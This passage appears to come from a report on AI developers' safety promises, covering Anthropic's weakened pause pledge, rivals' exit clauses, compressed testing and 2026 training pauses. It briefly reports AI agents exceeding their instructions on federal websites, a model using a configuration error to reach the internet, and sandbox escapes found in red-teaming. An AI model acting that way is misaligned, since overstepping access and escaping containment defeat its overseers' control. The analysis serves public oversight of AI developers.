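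Version 2.0, of October 2024, broadened the exception to Anthropic's commitments. The company could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection, but it would then have to press the US government for regulation. The same version relaxed one of the thresholds. Anthropic explains in its changelog that a model able to replicate and adapt on its own would no longer trigger stricter safeguards automatically, only more testing and faster preparation. The company had decided that this ability didn't require ASL-3 at the level it had first set.

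Anthropic made two more amendments in the spring of 2025. On March 31 it dropped its promise to have tests for the next safety level ready by the time it built models at the current one. It argued that dangerous abilities don't come neatly grouped into levels. On May 14 it narrowed the security standard for ASL-3. The standard had previously left only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" out of scope. The amended version left out all sophisticated insiders and anyone working for a foreign state, willingly or under pressure.

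Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3. Its previous major release came 87 days before Opus 4, so an amendment made on a random day in between would have about a one in eleven chance of falling in the last eight days. The amendment's content is more suspicious than its date, because Anthropic narrowed the same standard it was about to apply to Opus 4.

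Anthropic justified the change by saying that the main danger at this level came from many people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeated the filters than through theft by an employee. That view of the risk is reasonable, but it was just as true in October 2024, when Anthropic revised the scope of the same standard, so it doesn't explain why the change came in May.

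The last step came in February 2026. Once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the existing policy required the company to write a detailed case that it had misalignment risks under control. On February 10, Anthropic said Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but admitted that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of the policy, which no longer contained the threshold.

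| Before February 2026 | In version 3.0 |
|---|---|
| Pause if the required safeguards aren't ready | Removed, except in two situations that depend on rivals |
| Protect model weights from theft by states at higher thresholds | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Write a case on misalignment risks once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | Threshold removed, though Risk Reports may cover some of the same ground |
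| Keep ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse | Still binding, whatever rivals do |
| No regular report on overall risk | A new duty to publish one every three to six months |
| No public list of safety goals with dates | A new duty to keep one, but the goals themselves aren't binding |

Both situations involve models able to automate or greatly speed up the work of large research teams. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. It also promises a "significant effort" to copy any better safeguard that a rival has shown to be affordable, but does not promise to delay a model to do so.

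Mowshowitz points out that this leaves out the situation he considers most likely, in which a strong competitor with weaker safeguards is close behind. Anthropic does not promise to hold back in that case. But unlike the old policy, the new one requires both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, to approve the Risk Report if Anthropic goes ahead largely because other companies' models are already dangerous.

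The changes since February have gone in different directions. In April Anthropic gave the trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. That month it also clarified that doubling the pace of AI progress, one sign that a model has passed the highest threshold, meant doubling progress and not researchers' productivity. That standard is harder to meet, because doubling productivity doesn't necessarily double progress.

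In May Anthropic rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The February text required the potential for damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. In the July version, comparable damage is enough, which should make the threshold easier to reach. But the model must now be able to replace scarce world-leading specialists; before, it only had to help a team significantly. The wording alone doesn't show which change matters more.

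### The case for dropping the pledge

Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If it stopped while others continued, it says, the least careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone". The company concedes in the policy that "this situation has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

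This argument is plausible, but it doesn't explain the rewrite, because the October 2024 exit clause already covered the case where a rival went ahead without equivalent safeguards. The rewrite changed the default level of safeguards. According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't match them, but it now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

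Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, led the rewrite. He has a better explanation of why the exit wasn't enough. Using it would have meant declaring publicly that AI had become dangerous, and he expects a long period in which a developer can neither show that the risk is low nor persuade others that it is high. Anthropic had already met this problem with biological weapons. More than nine months after switching on the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, even with a large randomised trial.

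Karnofsky argues that if Anthropic paused during such a period, it would look alarmist and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit, and that some of them would treat the pause as an opportunity. He doesn't rule out that a pause by one company could someday be right, but he doubts that anyone could write down the conditions in advance.

Karnofsky also argues that the old rules distorted Anthropic's judgement of its own models. Declaring that a model had passed one of the highest thresholds could have forced the company to stop, so its staff were under enormous pressure to find that it hadn't. He doesn't think they made any unreasonable decisions, so the evidence for the distortion is mostly his own account of the pressure. That account fits Anthropic's admission two weeks earlier that its judgements had become more subjective than it liked.

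Any threshold with burdensome consequences creates this pressure. Anthropic removed the consequence, but it could instead have let outsiders decide whether a model had passed the threshold. In February it said that no well-established organisations existed to do this kind of review. By October it had given six METR staff access close to that of its own employees, so outside review now looks more practical.

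Karnofsky also complains that the pledge led safety staff to pursue the wrong goals. To meet the ASL-3 standard, the security team focused on a few measures, especially limits on how much data could leave the company's network, which would slow anyone copying a model's weights. He thinks this was a reasonable bet but worries that ordinary security received too little attention. The next level was worse, because it seemed to require protection from state-backed hackers within a couple of years. He saw no way to achieve that without pausing, perhaps for years, so staff could only try projects that were unlikely to succeed or improve security slowly and hope for more time.

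Karnofsky concludes that safety goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. His main example of success is Anthropic's set of filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons, which needed cooperation from many teams with other priorities. He believes the filters were built mainly because the company's leaders backed a public goal, and that the threat of a pause mattered little. He may be right, but Anthropic built them under the old policy, when failing to do so could have held up a model, so the example can't show which mattered more. The Roadmap is a test of his view, and so far Anthropic has kept five of its seven promises that have fallen due, three of which were easy.

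The argument that the old goals were unachievable is also too broad. Karnofsky cites RAND, an American research organisation, which has said that its highest level of protection for model weights, Security Level 5, isn't currently possible. But the standard Anthropic moved to its industry recommendations was Level 4. Karnofsky thinks Level 4 would also have been too much for a fast-moving company in the time available, but that is a judgement about cost and speed that RAND's statement doesn't directly support.

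### Whether people had relied on it

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was right to announce the change before it had to break the pledge. But he objects that Anthropic had let people believe the pledge was firm, and that they had relied on it in making decisions, including whether to work for the company or support it. He argues that withdrawing a mistaken promise may be correct, but that the company should still lose some trust for doing so.

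Most of his evidence comes from public exchanges. When a critic wrote that the first RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic couldn't have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, a long-standing critic of the company, says its employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy stated its conditions clearly, not that they would never change.

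The most useful witness is Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the rewrite and has no obvious reason to overstate the case against it. He acknowledges that much of the 2023 text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, gave "a much more ironclad view" of the commitments than the company now takes. He says this showed poor judgement, including his own. He also thinks the policy helped recruit people worried about AI safety, though it mattered less than a looser belief that Anthropic would not push AI abilities forward.

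Anthropic's defenders can reply that the company always reserved the right to revise the policy and had some kind of exit from it. Karnofsky says a voluntary pause was never a main aim of such policies. He hoped they would push companies to work harder on safety and give governments something to build on. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* contrasts this with his earlier description of the commitments, which included the words "if needed, we will delay AI deployment and/or development". The commenter accepts that the earlier text also discussed exits and relied mainly on government action, but finds it odd to read the quoted words as applying only if everyone else delayed too.

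People may reasonably rely on a promise even if the company can revise it at any time, because the promise still tells them what the company currently intends. Anthropic kept the pledge in public for a year after it had begun to doubt it. Karnofsky started pushing for the rewrite in February 2025. Thomas says staff could read early discussions of something similar that January, and that drafts close to the final version had been widely visible inside the company for at least three months. The public got the new policy on the day it took effect. Someone who took a job at Anthropic in the autumn of 2025 because of the pledge would have had good reason to want to know that it was being reconsidered.

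According to Mowshowitz, the board had approved the changes only "very recently", so Anthropic could say it had nothing definite to announce. It could still have said that it was reconsidering the pledge. Companies disclose this kind of uncertainty about products. OpenAI did so in July 2025, when Altman warned that he didn't know how long the tests on its open-weights model would take.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI, at first viewed Anthropic's rewrite, which removed its pledge to pause, negatively, but became more positive. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so they thought losing the pledge mattered less than it seemed to. They compare three options: keeping the pledge and actually pausing, keeping it but using its escape clause when the time came, or dropping it openly. They prefer the third, and argue that the second would have tempted Anthropic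 to claim that its own models added little to the danger.

That comparison leaves out a fourth option: dropping the general pledge and keeping narrower promises that Anthropic can meet. Williams and Freund suggest some, such as minimum staffing or funding for the Roadmap's goals, or board approval before releasing any model above a certain level of ability. Anthropic could have kept such promises without falling behind anyone, so its argument about competition is no reason to avoid them. Williams and Freund also think the company's own reasoning obliges it to campaign harder for regulation, since only governments could make everyone stop together.

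Chris Painter of METR raised a different worry, that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise slowly and nobody would warn of it. A fixed threshold at least provides a moment when people have to decide whether to go on. Risk Reports partly address this, because Anthropic must say in them if it thinks the industry's overall risk is high. But the company can still release the model after publishing that conclusion.

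Mowshowitz has promised to admit that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost to itself.

### What other developers allow themselves

OpenAI, like Anthropic, makes its safeguards depend on its rivals. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "more protective". OpenAI would decide whether it had met these conditions, but the public acknowledgement would at least give outsiders a date to record.

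Google's escape clause, in its framework since February 2025, is broader because it depends on whether other companies adopt similar protocols. It could therefore excuse Google before any rival has released anything dangerous. Meta's exception for security measures that aren't "commercially practicable" concerns cost rather than competitors, but a company under pressure from rivals could probably use either clause.

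In its July 2026 Index, the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally. The finding is well supported for Anthropic, which announced the change, and for OpenAI, whose exit clause is public. The Index offers less evidence for Google DeepMind and Meta. One reviewer judged that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also retreated, but the institute's discussion of safety frameworks quotes no wording from either company.

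A reviewer also blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining safety frameworks across the industry. Version 3.0 can't have caused Google's and OpenAI's exits, the other exits that are easiest to date, because those came about a year earlier. Anthropic's wider exit of October 2024 did come before both. Google's followed four months later and OpenAI's two months after that. This order fits imitation, but it also fits three companies facing the same competition and reaching the same conclusion separately.

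The institute notes that in 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all still supported the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if several leading companies in different countries stopped together under terms that everyone could verify. Under this position, no company has to do anything until all of them agree. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to stop alone, which an outsider could have checked by looking at one company's conduct.

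### A rule for recording rewrites

When a company rewrites a promise, the record should keep the original wording and note who disclosed the change, how many days remained before the original promise would have applied, and whether the new promise is stricter or weaker, which determines the score.

- If the replacement asks more and is due no later, it takes over the row.
- If it asks less, or there is no replacement, the original row stays. A promise with a date is scored on that date. A promise that depends on an event stays open until the event happens, and is then scored against the original wording.
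- If it asks more in one respect and less in another, the promise is split into separate rows.

A weakened promise can't count toward the on-time rate until the event it is tied to happens. The report therefore needs a separate figure for the share of all promises that a company weakened or withdrew before they fell due. Otherwise, a company could keep a perfect on-time rate by cancelling every promise it expected to miss.

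Anthropic, for example, promised to have tests for the next safety level ready by the time it released a model under ASL-3. It withdrew that promise on March 31, 2025, and released such a model 52 days later. By then it had defined some of the higher thresholds but not the tests, so the promise counts as a miss with partial delivery. Anthropic could object that it applied ASL-3 as a precaution, without having decided that the model needed it. That would make the due date uncertain, but it wouldn't be a reason to leave the withdrawn promise out.

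The number of days left before a threshold is reached is often unknown, so the recorder can use the company's own forecasts to set the earliest and latest dates, just as they would record a vague launch date as a range. A company also can't rewrite a joint promise on its own. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave themselves more room in setting thresholds when they changed their own frameworks, but this didn't cancel their Seoul promise to hold back any model whose risks exceeded those thresholds. The record should still list that promise as open.

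The table applies the rule to three safety promises and two products.

| Original promise | Who disclosed the change | Time left | Replacement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: ASL-3 security against most insiders | Anthropic, in its changelog | 8 days | Asks less | Fell due May 22, 2025; unknown, probably missed |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards aren't ready | Anthropic, on the day it took effect | About one to two years | Asks less, but adds reports | Weakened, not yet due |
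| OpenAI: safeguards that don't depend on rivals | OpenAI, in its announcement | Ten months at most | Asks less if a rival goes first | Weakened, no known use of the exit |
| OpenAI: separate launch of o3 | Altman, in a post | 44 days | GPT-5, promised for later | Restored, then 19 days late |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.5 Opus | Nobody | None | Claude Opus 4, 142 days late | Never delivered |

The first row is the worst of the three safety cases, although it attracted far less attention than the pause. Karnofsky says some employees had believed Anthropic was aiming to stop even technical staff with authorised access from stealing model weights. He says this goal was unrealistic in the time available. If the original standard required this protection, Anthropic would have missed it at launch. Anthropic called the amendment a "minor revision", but it published and explained the change, so a careful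 reader could have found it in time.

It is harder to say when the pause pledge would have fallen due. Anthropic thinks AI could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and Karnofsky says its leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would pass the highest thresholds within two years. By those forecasts, the company gave between one and two years' warning, which is better than changing the pledge in the week of a launch. The promise to write a case on misalignment risks is counted separately. It had much less time left before it fell due, since Anthropic was already struggling to show that its newest model hadn't triggered it.

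OpenAI's row has a limit because the company rated GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity in February 2026, less than ten months after it added the exit. Its rule on safeguards before release was certainly in force by then. If OpenAI has never used the exit, weakening the promise has so far made no difference to what the company did.

Among product launches, o3 is the closest match to a rewritten safety promise. OpenAI cancelled its separate launch and planned to build it into GPT-5, which would have given users more but made them wait longer. OpenAI later restored the separate launch. Because the original promise had a date, o3 still counts as late despite the cancellation.

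Anthropic explained at length why it was dropping its pledge to pause, but it doesn't appear to have announced that it was dropping Claude 3.5 Opus. Claude Opus 4 doesn't count as delivery of the missing model, and by the same standard the new Risk Reports don't count as delivery of the pledge, however informative they are.

Renaming a promised product or standard does not make it a new promise. Musk promised a model under an internal label and released it as Grok 4.5, and it counts as the same model. A safety standard that is renamed but keeps its content should likewise keep its row. Content can also change without the name showing it, so the recorder has to compare what the old and new versions require.

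An unannounced change can also strengthen a commitment. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Google DeepMind issued version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026 without a press release, the only version to appear that way. The review considers version 3.1 an improvement overall, mainly because it adds an earlier warning level and a stricter security standard. Google DeepMind (2025) describes the new level in a note added to its announcement of the previous version. Under the rule, the missing press release affects who disclosed the change, not whether the new version requires more.

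The comparison with products can reverse depending on how the weakened pledges are counted. Four of the five leading developers that appear in both records met the Seoul deadline for a safety framework, while the five together met 52% of their launch dates. Counting the four weakened pause pledges as failures would cut their safety score from four out of five (80%) to four out of nine (44%). That is the harshest way to count, since none of the four pledges is known to have fallen due. The most generous way is to leave them out, as any measure based only on delay would.

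## Judging whether safety work delays launches or launches cut it short

Separate scores for launches and safety work don't show how one affects the other. When a company finds a problem shortly before a launch, it can postpone the launch, which hurts its product record and protects its safety record. Or it can cut the safety work short and launch on the announced date.

Suppose a model needs 30 days of safety tests but is ready for testing only 20 days before its announced launch. The company has three options besides cancelling the launch.

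| What the company does | Launch slip (days) | Report slip (days) | Cost to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postpones the launch until the tests are finished | +10 | 0 | None |
| Launches on time, then finishes the tests and the report | 0 | +10 | Ten days of use before the tests are finished |
| Launches on time with shorter tests and a report on the day | 0 | 0 | Ten days of testing lost |

The last option gives the company a perfect score on both records, even though it did the least testing.

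If companies usually postpone launches for safety, their safety reports should be on time even when launches are late, and they should give safety as the reason before the planned launch date passes. If they usually cut safety work short, late and missing reports should be most common among launches that happen on time. Testing periods should also be shorter when a rival is about to release a product.

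Ten launches appear in both the table of launch dates and the table of safety reports. Companies published a report on launch day for six of the seven on-time launches and two of the three late ones. The two exceptions were both xAI's. It launched Grok 4 on time but published the report six weeks later, as we would expect if the launch took priority. Grok 3 launched late and had no report. Ten launches are too few to establish a pattern, and the dates don't show whether companies shortened their tests. Evidence of that has to come from people who took part in the testing.

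### Accounts of compressed testing

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google presented its own new AI products. In July the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date and that staff had felt pressured to rush the tests for catastrophic risks. A member of the team responsible for the tests said that it had squeezed them into one week, and that this was enough time to complete them but not the best way to work. Another source said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release.

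OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. It also said it had held back some features to continue its safety work, and the new voice mode did come out late, partly for safety reasons. But OpenAI released the text model from the same launch on the chosen day, after a compressed test.

With the date fixed and only a week to work in, OpenAI would have had little time to investigate a worrying result or fix the problem, though the account doesn't show that it skipped any test. OpenAI published the system card on August 8, 87 days after the launch.

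In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, reported that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to test new models, compared with several months in the past. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months, and one said some dangerous abilities had become apparent only after two months of testing. Some testers of o3, which OpenAI was then about to release, had less than a week.

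OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and its head of safety systems said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI often tested earlier versions of a model instead of the one it released. OpenAI said those versions were essentially the same as the final ones.

OpenAI released o3 and its system card on April 16, 2025, within the two weeks Altman had promised on April 4, so both appear on time when measured from that promise. But METR, one of the outside testers, wrote that it had done its work in a relatively short time. If the testers' accounts are right, o3 is an example of the third option in the table above.

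A fall in testing time from months to days doesn't mean testing became worse by the same proportion. Anthropic's automated red-teaming system was far faster than human contestants, which supports OpenAI's point about automation. But automation mostly speeds up tests that somebody has already thought of. The GPT-4 tester described a danger that people found by spending a long time with the model, and faster standard tests can't fully replace that time.

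The best evidence on testing time in 2026 concerns GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released it 27 days after committing to outside evaluation, so any testing that began after the commitment lasted less than four weeks. That is more time than some testers had for o3 and much less than GPT-4's testers had, though some Astra evaluators may have had access before the commitment. OpenAI says it now requires stronger evidence of safe behaviour throughout training, so a smaller share of the testing may now happen in the weeks before launch. To compare models fairly, we would need to know how many days each tester had with the final version.

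### What the companies stopped

Developers announced more pauses in 2026 than in any earlier year covered here. Most of them affected training or access to a model, and only one affected a launch with a public date.

| What stopped | How long | Company's reason | Public launch date missed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ChatGPT's adult mode | From December 2025 | Age checks not ready | Yes |
| Anthropic: public access to Mythos-class models | April to June 2026 | Hacking ability | No |
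| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks, announced August 18 | Attack on Hugging Face; Astra's hacking ability | No |
| OpenAI: training of its latest models | Up to four weeks from late September | A model reached the internet | No |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, November to January | Higher standard for security and alignment | No |
| Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Until its filters improve | Filters against misuse not good enough | None known |

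In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had similar tools. The company said it did not plan to release that model to everyone, but wanted to make models of the same class widely available once it had suitable safeguards. It released the first such model, Claude Fable 5, to the public about two months later. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #172* that it came with strong safeguards.

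OpenAI's first pause applied to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for doing well. The company wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had stopped this training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. During that time, it strengthened its research environments, tested them with attacks, and extended its monitoring. When it published the post on August 18, its largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller runs continued. The pause was narrower than the headline of Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) might suggest.

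OpenAI paused training again in late September. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) reported that the decision came hours after the company disclosed several summer incidents in which its agents exceeded their instructions on federal websites. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gave a different cause, a September incident in which a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet.

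Reuters' explanation better fits what OpenAI changed. On October 23 the company said it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models after barring internet access during their training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The announcement came four weeks after the pause began, but training may have restarted earlier.

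### Did Anthropic pause training or releases?

News reports of Anthropic's announcement on November 30 disagreed about whether the company had held up training or release. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported a delay in training. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported a pause in general releases. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that the six-week delay applied to the release.

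Anthropic has both delayed work for safety and cut safety work short for launches, but its delay of at least six weeks applied only to training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. The company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay.

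In a separate passage that Johnson quotes, Amodei wrote that Anthropic was keeping its newest models from the general public until its misuse filters improved, and that this had meant "pushing back some model launches". He did not give the length of that pause. Anthropic had also limited how its own staff used a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. These three decisions had different reasons, so a record of delays should list each separately.

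### The postponed adult mode

ChatGPT's adult mode is the only one of these cases in which a company clearly missed a public launch date for a safety reason. In October 2025, Altman promised that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults in December. In December, Fidji Simo, who then ran OpenAI's applications business, moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. The company wanted to get better at estimating users' ages first, so that it could keep minors out.

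In March 2026 OpenAI postponed the feature again, this time to concentrate on work it considered more important to more users. Someone who knew only the first explanation would attribute the whole delay to safety. The first postponement is good evidence that safety work can delay a product, because OpenAI gave up a date its chief executive had announced publicly. It is weaker evidence that work on severe risks would do the same. Age checks protect children from sexual content, but they also protect OpenAI from lawsuits, and few people would have blamed the company for taking longer over them.

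### How much the pauses show

Outsiders can't measure a delay without knowing the original date. Amodei writes that Anthropic pushed back some launches, but in the passage Johnson quotes he names neither the models nor the dates. Anthropic also withheld Mythos, which it could probably have sold widely, but it had never publicly promised to release it. None of these decisions changes a company's on-time rate under the rules used for products.

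The launch record may underestimate how often safety work delays products, because companies seldom announce dates for their models and can move private ones without anyone noticing. It could also overestimate these delays, because companies can describe an ordinary delay as a safety measure. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, described online commenters who suspected that safety pauses could become an excuse for disappointing training runs. It would be hard for an outsider to tell a real safety pause from a delay with another cause.

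A commenter on StanislavKrym's post raised a similar doubt about Anthropic, suggesting that the company might have just finished pretraining one set of models and be about to spend its computing power on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that such a public statement would be risky to fake, because an employee could expose it. That risk makes an outright lie unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against a real pause that happened to come at a convenient time.

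METR's staff inside Anthropic could settle the question by confirming when the company had planned to start pretraining. They could do the same for launches if Anthropic gave them its internal dates in advance and let them publish any changes later.

OpenAI's August pause had little visible effect on the company's next launch. According to Liu, Altman said he still expected to release a new model soon and that the pause would affect later ones. OpenAI released Astra 16 days after announcing the pause. The pause may delay a later model, but OpenAI had given no public date for one, so nobody will be able to measure the delay.

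OpenAI did take on other burdens. Liu reports the company's estimate that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. In October OpenAI also used its strongest models to attack its new barriers. The weaknesses they found made the pause more than a gesture. *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists, among other findings, new routes to the internet, communication between supposedly isolated tasks, and ways of escaping from hardened virtual machines.

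Both of OpenAI's training pauses, however, followed incidents. They show that the company will stop when something has visibly gone wrong, but not that it will stop because its tests are incomplete. Anthropic's pretraining delay is better evidence, since Amodei says no incident caused it. But it came after a summer in which several companies' models had escaped from test environments, and months of criticism from safety researchers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that a coalition had declared Anthropic not to be a safe AI lab days before the company's stock market debut.

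Whether Anthropic's six-week delay is large depends on what one measures. Amodei calls it very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it would push back the arrival of dangerous AI abilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. The figure is so small mainly because Anthropic's research continues during the delay.

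Lifland expects more from a less prominent part of the announcement, Anthropic's plan to experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a much more capable new model to help develop the next one. He estimates that if Anthropic kept to that rule as AI began to automate its own development, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. His forecasts come from a model with wide uncertainty. They also measure how much safer the delay makes the world, whereas Amodei's argument is about how much ground Anthropic loses to its rivals. A delay could lose the company a lot of ground and still do little to slow AI.

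Investors didn't seem to mind, as Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, eleven days after their debut. In Hendricks and Singhal's study, companies that announced product delays lost 5.25% of their value on average. One morning's trading is poor evidence, particularly as rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend. But Anthropic had given investors no date for its next model, so they couldn't react to a missed one. A company that wants the freedom to wait for safety work has a good reason not to announce launch dates.

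### Pauses that governments order

In June 2026, days after the launch of Fable 5, the US government imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #173*, officials cited a way around Fable's safeguards that Amazon had reported to them. The officials had called Amodei, who tried to explain why he thought shutting the model down was unnecessary.

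This interruption should be listed separately. Anthropic had already released Fable 5, so the shutdown didn't delay the launch. The order doesn't show that the company was cautious, since Anthropic had argued against it, nor does it show that Anthropic had skipped tests, unless the officials' account of the weakness was accurate.

The distinction will matter more if governments gain the power, which Amodei now proposes, to block releases and training that pose an unacceptable risk. A company could then appear to hold back more often without having become more willing to do so.

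### The reasons companies give for late products

Companies gave a public reason for only six of the sixteen late launches in the launch table. They cited safety as the reason for one of them and as part of the reason for another.

| Stated cause | Late launches | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Performance or unfinished work | Apple's rebuilt Siri, Grok 3.5 | 2 |
| Safety | ChatGPT's adult mode | 1 |
| Safety and infrastructure | Advanced voice mode | 1 |
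| Change of product plan | o3 | 1 |
| Staff busy with other events | GPT Store | 1 |
| Demand | None | 0 |
| No reason given | Five launches by xAI, three by Google, one each by Anthropic and Meta | 10 |

Some of the ten unexplained delays could have been for safety, but probably few were. Safety is a more flattering explanation than a model that doesn't work well enough, so a company would have little reason to hide it.

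Claude 3.5 Opus is one of the unexplained cases. In the interview where Amodei stopped giving a release date, he said the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku already matched the original Opus 3 while running faster and more cheaply, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*. That may have given Anthropic less reason to release another large model, but the company didn't cite it as the reason for the delay.

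Delays outside the table seem to be mostly due to performance. *Meta Delays 'Avocado' AI Model Again, Now Targeting May at the Earliest* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* report that Meta moved the model's release from the end of 2025 to early 2026, and then to May or later, because it wasn't yet competitive. Those dates were leaked, whereas OpenAI's open-weights model, which was delayed once for research and once for safety, met its first official date.

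High demand has restricted sales more than it has delayed launches. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much computing power, according to Siddiqui (2026), *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. OpenAI didn't announce that any product would be late, so this report doesn't count it as a launch delay. But the same shortage could affect safety work, which also needs computing power for tests and monitoring.

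### Why safety work might lose out

Safety promises were at least as punctual as launches on most of the counts so far. But companies more often left overdue safety work undone, and more often weakened safety promises before they were due. Several pressures could explain this difference, and each leads to different predictions.

Revenue is the most obvious reason to put launches ahead of safety work, since a new model brings in money and a safety report doesn't. Liu reports that OpenAI's revenue grew 18% between the first and second quarters of 2026, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Some investors were disappointed because Anthropic had earned more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter. OpenAI still paused part of its training that summer, so financial pressure evidently doesn't always prevent a pause. But this one came after a serious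 attack and barely affected the next launch.

Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest can't be aligned, and points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. This is a fair measure of priorities, but delaying the listing would not by itself have made any model safer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and at other times acts because outside events force it to.

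Competition makes a short delay more damaging because customers can go elsewhere. In his first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that commercial incentives could spur a "race to the bottom". Siddiqui reports that Altman also wanted rival companies to join any slowdown. In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended competition as a source of progress and choice and as a protection against concentrated power.

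GPT-4o launched a day before Google's event, which fits competition as an explanation. But on February 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released competing models and both published their reports on time. Competition explains pressure to shorten tests better than it explains missing documents. It also explains why several companies made their safeguards depend on what rivals do.

A shortage of staff can delay both safety work and product launches. Anthropic postponed a security project because it had moved people to other security work, and OpenAI's GPT Store was late because events had kept its staff busy. Nolan reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. If safety work speeds up over the next year, a shortage of staff was probably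 part of what delayed it. But staffing is partly a company's choice, and Anthropic could have moved at least some of these people before November.

Research uncertainty accounts for some long delays, such as Grok 5's, and for some vague promises, since nobody can say exactly when a method for controlling a more capable model will work. But uncertainty is a poor explanation for the clearest safety failures, because publishing a framework, or a report on tests a company says it has already run, requires no scientific breakthrough. On its roadmap, Anthropic finished an uncertain research goal early but fell short on some of the more routine testing.

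The last explanation is that safety staff lose their leverage once a product is out. Before launch, a missing test can delay a release that the rest of the company wants. Afterwards, the product is earning money, and finishing the report mainly benefits outsiders. The dates of the safety reports fit this well. Of the 24 releases checked earlier, 18 had a report on launch day, and none of the late reports arrived within the next three weeks. If companies had only needed a few more days, some reports should have come out in that period.

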